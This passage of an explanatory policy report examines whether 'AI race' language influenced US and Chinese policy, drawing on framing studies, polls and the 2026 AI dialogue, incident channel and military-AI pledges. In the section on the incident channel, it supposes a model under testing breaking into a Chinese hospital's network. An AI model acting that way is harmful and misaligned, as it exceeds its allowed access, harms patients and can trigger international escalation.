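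Imbrie and colleagues suggest that harder language in foreign-policy publications before 2015 may have encouraged a sense of competition among the wider public. The order of events is consistent with this, but foreign-policy writers and those writing for the wider public could both have been reacting to the same things, such as new products or military plans.

More recent studies have looked at official texts. *MDAF* (2026) describes an automated system for coding policy on China in the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Its preliminary results show that these governments increasingly described economic issues in terms of threat, competition and vulnerability after 2017. The study isn't about AI, but if officials began to write about trade in the same way, the language of an AI race may be one part of a general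 hardening towards China. It would then be a mistake to attribute everything that followed to the AI language.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* used a human reader instead of a search. The researcher went through six Senate hearings and grouped passages, most about three lines long, by theme. A reader can recognise a race framing that never uses the word "race", but the themes depend on one person's judgement. Also, a senator who repeats a witness's argument may have believed it before the hearing.

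PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a 2025 close-reading study from a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, finds a middle ground in how China, the United States and the European Union approach AI. Economic, security and status motives overlap, and governments rarely use the openings for cooperation that exist. In a German summary, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) argue that the arms-race metaphor distorts this picture and propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. Their finding about unused openings complicates any simple link between language and conduct.

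None of these methods reveals motives. A senator may say "race" because they believe it, because a donor likes it, or because it helps pass a bill they wanted anyway.

### The closest experiment

Unlike a count, an experiment can test the effect of messages by assigning them at random. If the groups then answer differently, the messages are the likely cause. The experiment closest to this question is from June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

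All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of about 500 read nothing more, while three other groups of about the same size each also read a short news article. All participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

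| Article | Person quoted | Support for military AI spending | Support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | No clear change | No clear change |
| The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Fell | No clear change |
| Same risk of war; AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | No clear change | No clear change |

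The size of the one effect is uncertain. The online version, Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports a 27 percent fall in agreement but doesn't explain what it is a percentage of. Zhang and Dafoe write in their own summary that the warning "slightly decreases" support, which is the safer description. People who declined to answer didn't skew the result, since 12 to 14 percent of every group chose "don't know" on the spending question, according to Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

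A more serious limitation for this question is that every participant, including those in the control group, read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of adding a patriotic argument or a warning, not the effect of calling AI development a race. The patriotic article may have failed because participants had already encountered its argument in the opening text or in years of news.

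The articles also differed in several ways. Two of them warned of a catastrophic war, but only the one that quoted Musk had an effect. The reason could be Musk, the appeal to common humanity in the Hawking article, or chance. Groups of 500 are also too small to detect slight effects reliably, so the articles that produced no clear change may still have had a small effect. Participants answered straight after reading, so we don't know whether the effect lasted a week.

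Many participants wanted both policies. Support for spending and support for cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. The correlation was only −0.12 even among people who had read the Musk warning. Bessent's combination of competition and dialogue in 2026 would probably have made sense to these participants.

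Experiments on this exact question seem to be very rare. Political scientists have tested how messages about a Chinese threat affect Americans' views on trade and foreign policy, but those messages were not about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries rated packages of AI regulations whose features varied at random. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. But the packages differed in how the regulation would work, not in whether AI was described as a race.

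There is even less evidence from China. Zhang and Dafoe's centre said it planned to survey people there. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities found that 31 percent thought the government should regulate AI and 6 percent thought it shouldn't. The students also ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from people's, as the least likely cause of human extinction on a list that included nuclear war and pandemics. The survey didn't compare responses to different framings, so it can't show whether official talk of a public good, or of "fierce international competition", influenced anyone.

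*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a pre-registered survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the US and China. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use. This is a correlation, and the 2018 warning was specifically about war, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the survey suggests that some people who hear that AI is dangerous may conclude that their own military should have it.

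### What polls show about slowing down

Polls can show how many people agree with the race framing, but not whether officials persuaded them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered at least 6. Respondents gave almost identical answers when asked how much a Chinese lead would worry them.

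People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from wider attitudes to China. If so, race language may work mainly by linking AI to a rivalry that people already believe in. The worry doesn't always affect what Americans do. DeepSeek's chatbot, released in January 2025, became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores.

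In June 2026 the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. That is lower than RAND's 72 percent, but Pew's labels express stronger support than a 6 out of 10, so the difference doesn't show that opinion changed. Many Americans weren't sure which country was more advanced in AI, but those who named China outnumbered those who named the United States by three to one, despite Trump's claims of a large US lead.

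People can agree that leadership in AI matters without giving anything up, so poll questions that force a choice are more informative. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a March poll, but a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI regulated paid for that poll. It also compared support for separate ideas, so respondents could favour both without choosing between them.

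Polls still rarely ask people to weigh AI oversight against its drawbacks. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, gives this as the reason for its survey.

Change Research asked about restraint by one side. Because of the security dilemma, it also matters whether people would accept a slowdown if China slowed down too and inspectors could verify it. Polls that set these conditions are hard to find. Support would probably be higher than for slowing down alone, because the main objection would no longer apply, but it might depend on whether people believed the inspectors.

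### From the public to officials

Even a large effect on the public might not extend to policymakers. They could be harder to persuade because they see classified reports and hear from lobbyists, and many have held views on China for decades. One of the intelligence officials who heard Sam Altman describe a Chinese AGI project in 2017 dismissed his account as a sales pitch.

Officials may also use race language without believing it. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that attaching "China" to a proposal helps to get things done in Washington. If so, the framing can help a proposal succeed without changing anyone's mind about China. But this is one observer's impression, and proposals framed this way have also failed. Congress, for example, rejected the moratorium on state AI laws after supporters had warned of losing the race. Abiri argues that race talk leads governments to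 deregulate, but relies on the reasons that officials and companies give in public.

Hiring could also explain why race language and race policies appear together. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. An administration that appoints people who already believe in a race will produce both the language and the policies, even if the language persuades no one.

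Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning congressional staff to read differently worded versions of the same proposal and comparing their recommendations. Such a test would be harder to run in Beijing, and it would also be harder to separate the effects of American words from those of American actions there. China sped up its work on chips after the United States restricted sales, and it would have had good reason to do so even if no American official had mentioned a race.

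## What did Washington and Beijing agree on AI in 2026?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments had not agreed to limit what AI either country may build.

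| Meeting | Agreed | Raised without agreement | American accounts | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | To start a government dialogue on AI | "Guardrails" to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Interviews with Trump and Bessent; nothing in the White House fact sheet | A Foreign Ministry answer to a question on 19 May |
| Washington, 23–25 September | To establish the dialogue formally and create an incident channel | New guardrails, which Trump was reluctant to add | Both agreements, using "super intelligence" | Both agreements, using "AI" |
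| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Closer coordination on AI risks | Bessent's interview the next day | Xi on keeping AI under human control; no military agreement |

### Geneva and Lima

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from five ministries and agencies as well as the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch,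 because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. This description is a little unfair to Beijing, whose science and industry ministries also took part, although a diplomat led its delegation.

The two sides also wanted to discuss different things. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan said that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". His own 2022 call for the largest possible lead, and the chip controls that followed, had given Beijing some reason to see it that way. Race language and the policy that came with it probably made these talks harder.

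In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' readouts included this. The wording would still allow AI to analyse radar data or recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. Some accounts describe the statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise.

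Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal" and said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. The new administration never put a second round on the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a review by the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, described the talks' results as modest.

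### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. After the first day of meetings, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University reports that Trump said on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

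The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May listed 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef, but did not mention AI. Two days later, Beijing confirmed the dialogue. Asked about it at a briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had still not formally announced it.

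The omission may mean little, since the fact sheet was written mainly for workers, farmers and industry. But Trump also had a political reason not to publicize talks with the country he was promising to beat. Two days after Guo spoke, Trump postponed his AI order, citing the American lead.

Bessent's focus on criminals and terrorists made the subject easier for both governments, because a government can agree to keep a model away from terrorists without giving up any of its own plans. Malay Mail (2026) reported that analysts had expected the two governments to share concerns about autonomous weapons and AI-designed bioweapons as well. But Bessent also said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into its models and "roll those out to the world", and Beijing is unlikely to join a dialogue for that purpose.

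Trump first said that chips "didn't come up" in the leaders' talks, then that the subject "did come up" and that "something could happen". During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, with a limit of 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had not delivered any by late May. The Fudan scholars consider chips the most verifiable test of both sides' sincerity about AI dialogue. That test suits Beijing because it mostly measures things the United States controls.

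### Washington in September

The US and China held the first round of their new AI dialogue before Xi arrived in Washington. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office, with Bessent leading the American side. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

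Putting AI in the trade talks has advantages because the trade negotiators already meet often and both leaders trust them. But they are not experts in testing models, and they may be tempted to give up progress on AI in return for a lower tariff. In Geneva, American experts met Chinese diplomats, but by 2026 trade officials were in charge on both sides.

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a "communication channel for AI incidents". Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

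The White House and Beijing published nearly the same two promises on AI, so these are the best-documented agreements of the year. The differences are minor. For example, American officials wrote that the next exchange would occur "by" November, and Chinese officials wrote "in" November.

The official texts don't support reports that the two governments agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, because neither used the word "guardrails" in its September passage on AI. The word comes from remarks by Trump and Bessent in May about possible future work. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

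Beijing sees the dialogue as an addition to global AI governance, while the Trump administration rejects such governance and so may see the dialogue as a replacement. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China was willing to continue it but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

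### The incident channel and exchanges on testing

Suppose a model that an American company is testing breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. If Washington warned them quickly, it could explain what had happened and help the hospital respond. Chinese officials might not believe the warning, but they could check the details it gave.

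The two governments have revealed much less about the channel than some press comparisons to the nuclear hotline suggest. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Companies would usually notice an incident first, so the channel would also depend on how quickly they told their own governments.

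Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a narrow, voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. The channel would cover misuse by criminals, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental cross-border effects. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges between emergencies, which is sensible because an existing channel can fail in a crisis. For example, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

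Logogram proposes handling clearly hostile acts by either state through other channels. This rule would be hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, when nobody may know whether a government was responsible. Officials would also have to choose a channel after a military accident. R. David Edelman worries about an anti-aircraft system that uses AI shooting down a plane, and in that case they could use either the AI channel or whatever the two armed forces set up under their memorandum.

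The governments have made less progress on testing models before release. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said only that "we also expect to exchange best practices" on testing. The summary above The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) turned his expectation into a statement that the dialogue "will share testing methods". Exchanging best practices would also reveal much less than sharing test results or giving access to the models. The American government's tests of models' hacking ability are classified, so its officials could tell Beijing little about some of the most important tests.

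### Did Xi agree to call it "super intelligence"?

After the September summit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's own texts do not support this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council confirming an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" a day later.

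On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House changed one of the priorities listed on its website from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", but kept a link to AI.gov.

Chinese state media kept the American term "super intelligence" separate from China's "artificial intelligence". In Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting, republished in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence". A Chinese-language report by Phoenix Television on Bessent's speech, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), puts the American term in quotation marks and then calls the risks AI risks.

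Xi may have politely accepted that Trump would use his own word, "superintelligence," or the White House may have overstated what Xi said. China's government has not adopted the word and has good reason not to, because an official "superintelligence" dialogue could make China appear to have joined a race to build AI far more capable than people.

The American wording could also mislead people about the talks, since the September texts cover AI in general. American officials will need another word if they later want to discuss superintelligence in the strict sense.

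### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

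Xinhua's readout does not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. China's Foreign Ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The White House titled its fact sheet *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026).

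The most substantial claim about the meeting came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

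One of these promises covers any military decision, while the others cover only major ones. Bessent did not define "major", so a government could decide that a drone strike or a cyberattack on a power station didn't count. "Involved" is vague too. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine is involved, but may have no real chance to disagree. The wording about operations also seems to allow a ship's guns to fire automatically at incoming missiles, as some already do. This is probably sensible, because people may be too slow to stop a missile.

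Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much more general. Since 2023, Chinese officials have called for all AI to remain under human control. The Lima statement is better established because both governments published it. If Beijing confirms Bessent's account, the new agreement will go significantly further than Lima by covering conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

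Another outcome of the summit was a pledge by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin to hold a dialogue on nuclear risk, though without any new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes. The dialogue might help with the nuclear part, since it would be an obvious place to ask Russia to join the Lima statement, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants.

### Rivalry in the same weeks

The Commerce Department filed its new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the same week, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

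The meeting went ahead despite this. In Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump tells Xi that the two countries will never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." The May summit in Beijing also took place amid disputes. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) reports that Washington sanctioned three Chinese companies around that time over satellite images that had helped Iran, and that the White House had just accused Chinese groups of stealing American AI. In August, a month before the first AI talks, Trump boasted that the United States was "way ahead of number two" (IANS, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026).

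Race language did not block cooperation in 2026. In a single interview, Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It may have delayed cooperation. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the first round under Trump. But Biden's officials also went eight months without arranging a second meeting, and the two countries spent much of 2025 in a trade war that had little to do with AI. A new government might have neglected its predecessor's project anyway.

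Race language seems to have had more influence on what the governments were willing to discuss. Both can keep every promise they made in 2026 and still develop AI as fast as they can. Warning a rival about an accident or keeping officers involved in military decisions doesn't slow a laboratory down. Exchanges on testing might if they led to shared standards for release, but those are still only expected. Trump cited the American lead as his reason for resisting further guardrails, which directly links the race framing to a limit on cooperation.

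Beijing hasn't publicly offered to slow its own developers either, so a less competitive American president might have obtained much the same agreements sooner.

### Sceptical and hopeful readings

After the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts. Many Chinese commentators were just as sceptical. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage, and they expected it to tighten its controls further, which it did with the November chip rule.

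They say the United States is willing to talk because China is catching up, whereas Bessent says China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. Both explanations could be partly true. Each also lets a government present the talks at home as a sign of its strength, which may make the talks easier to continue.

The hopeful view of cooperation starts from dangers that neither government can deal with alone. Just before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Trump was right to put AI on the agenda because American models had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, Chinese models would soon have similar abilities, and people could misuse either country's models anywhere. This argument holds even if the two governments distrust each other and have poor relations. It also explains why they found it easiest to agree on incidents and non-state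 actors.

Tsinghua CISS, the centre in Beijing where Xiao Qian works, sees signs that the US and China increasingly agree that AI safety is important, partly because leaders of AI laboratories in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for AGI. But those leaders can't make commitments for their governments, and some of them are also racing to build AGI.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That prospect may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

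The sceptics are right that the talks have so far not restrained either side's AI development. There is more reason for hope about preventing accidents, where even a little communication could help a great deal. CBS News reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

The first round of the dialogue took place in September, but by 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange planned for November had gone ahead. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have to divide their attention there between AI and trade, because they have yet to settle $30 billion in tariff cuts and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
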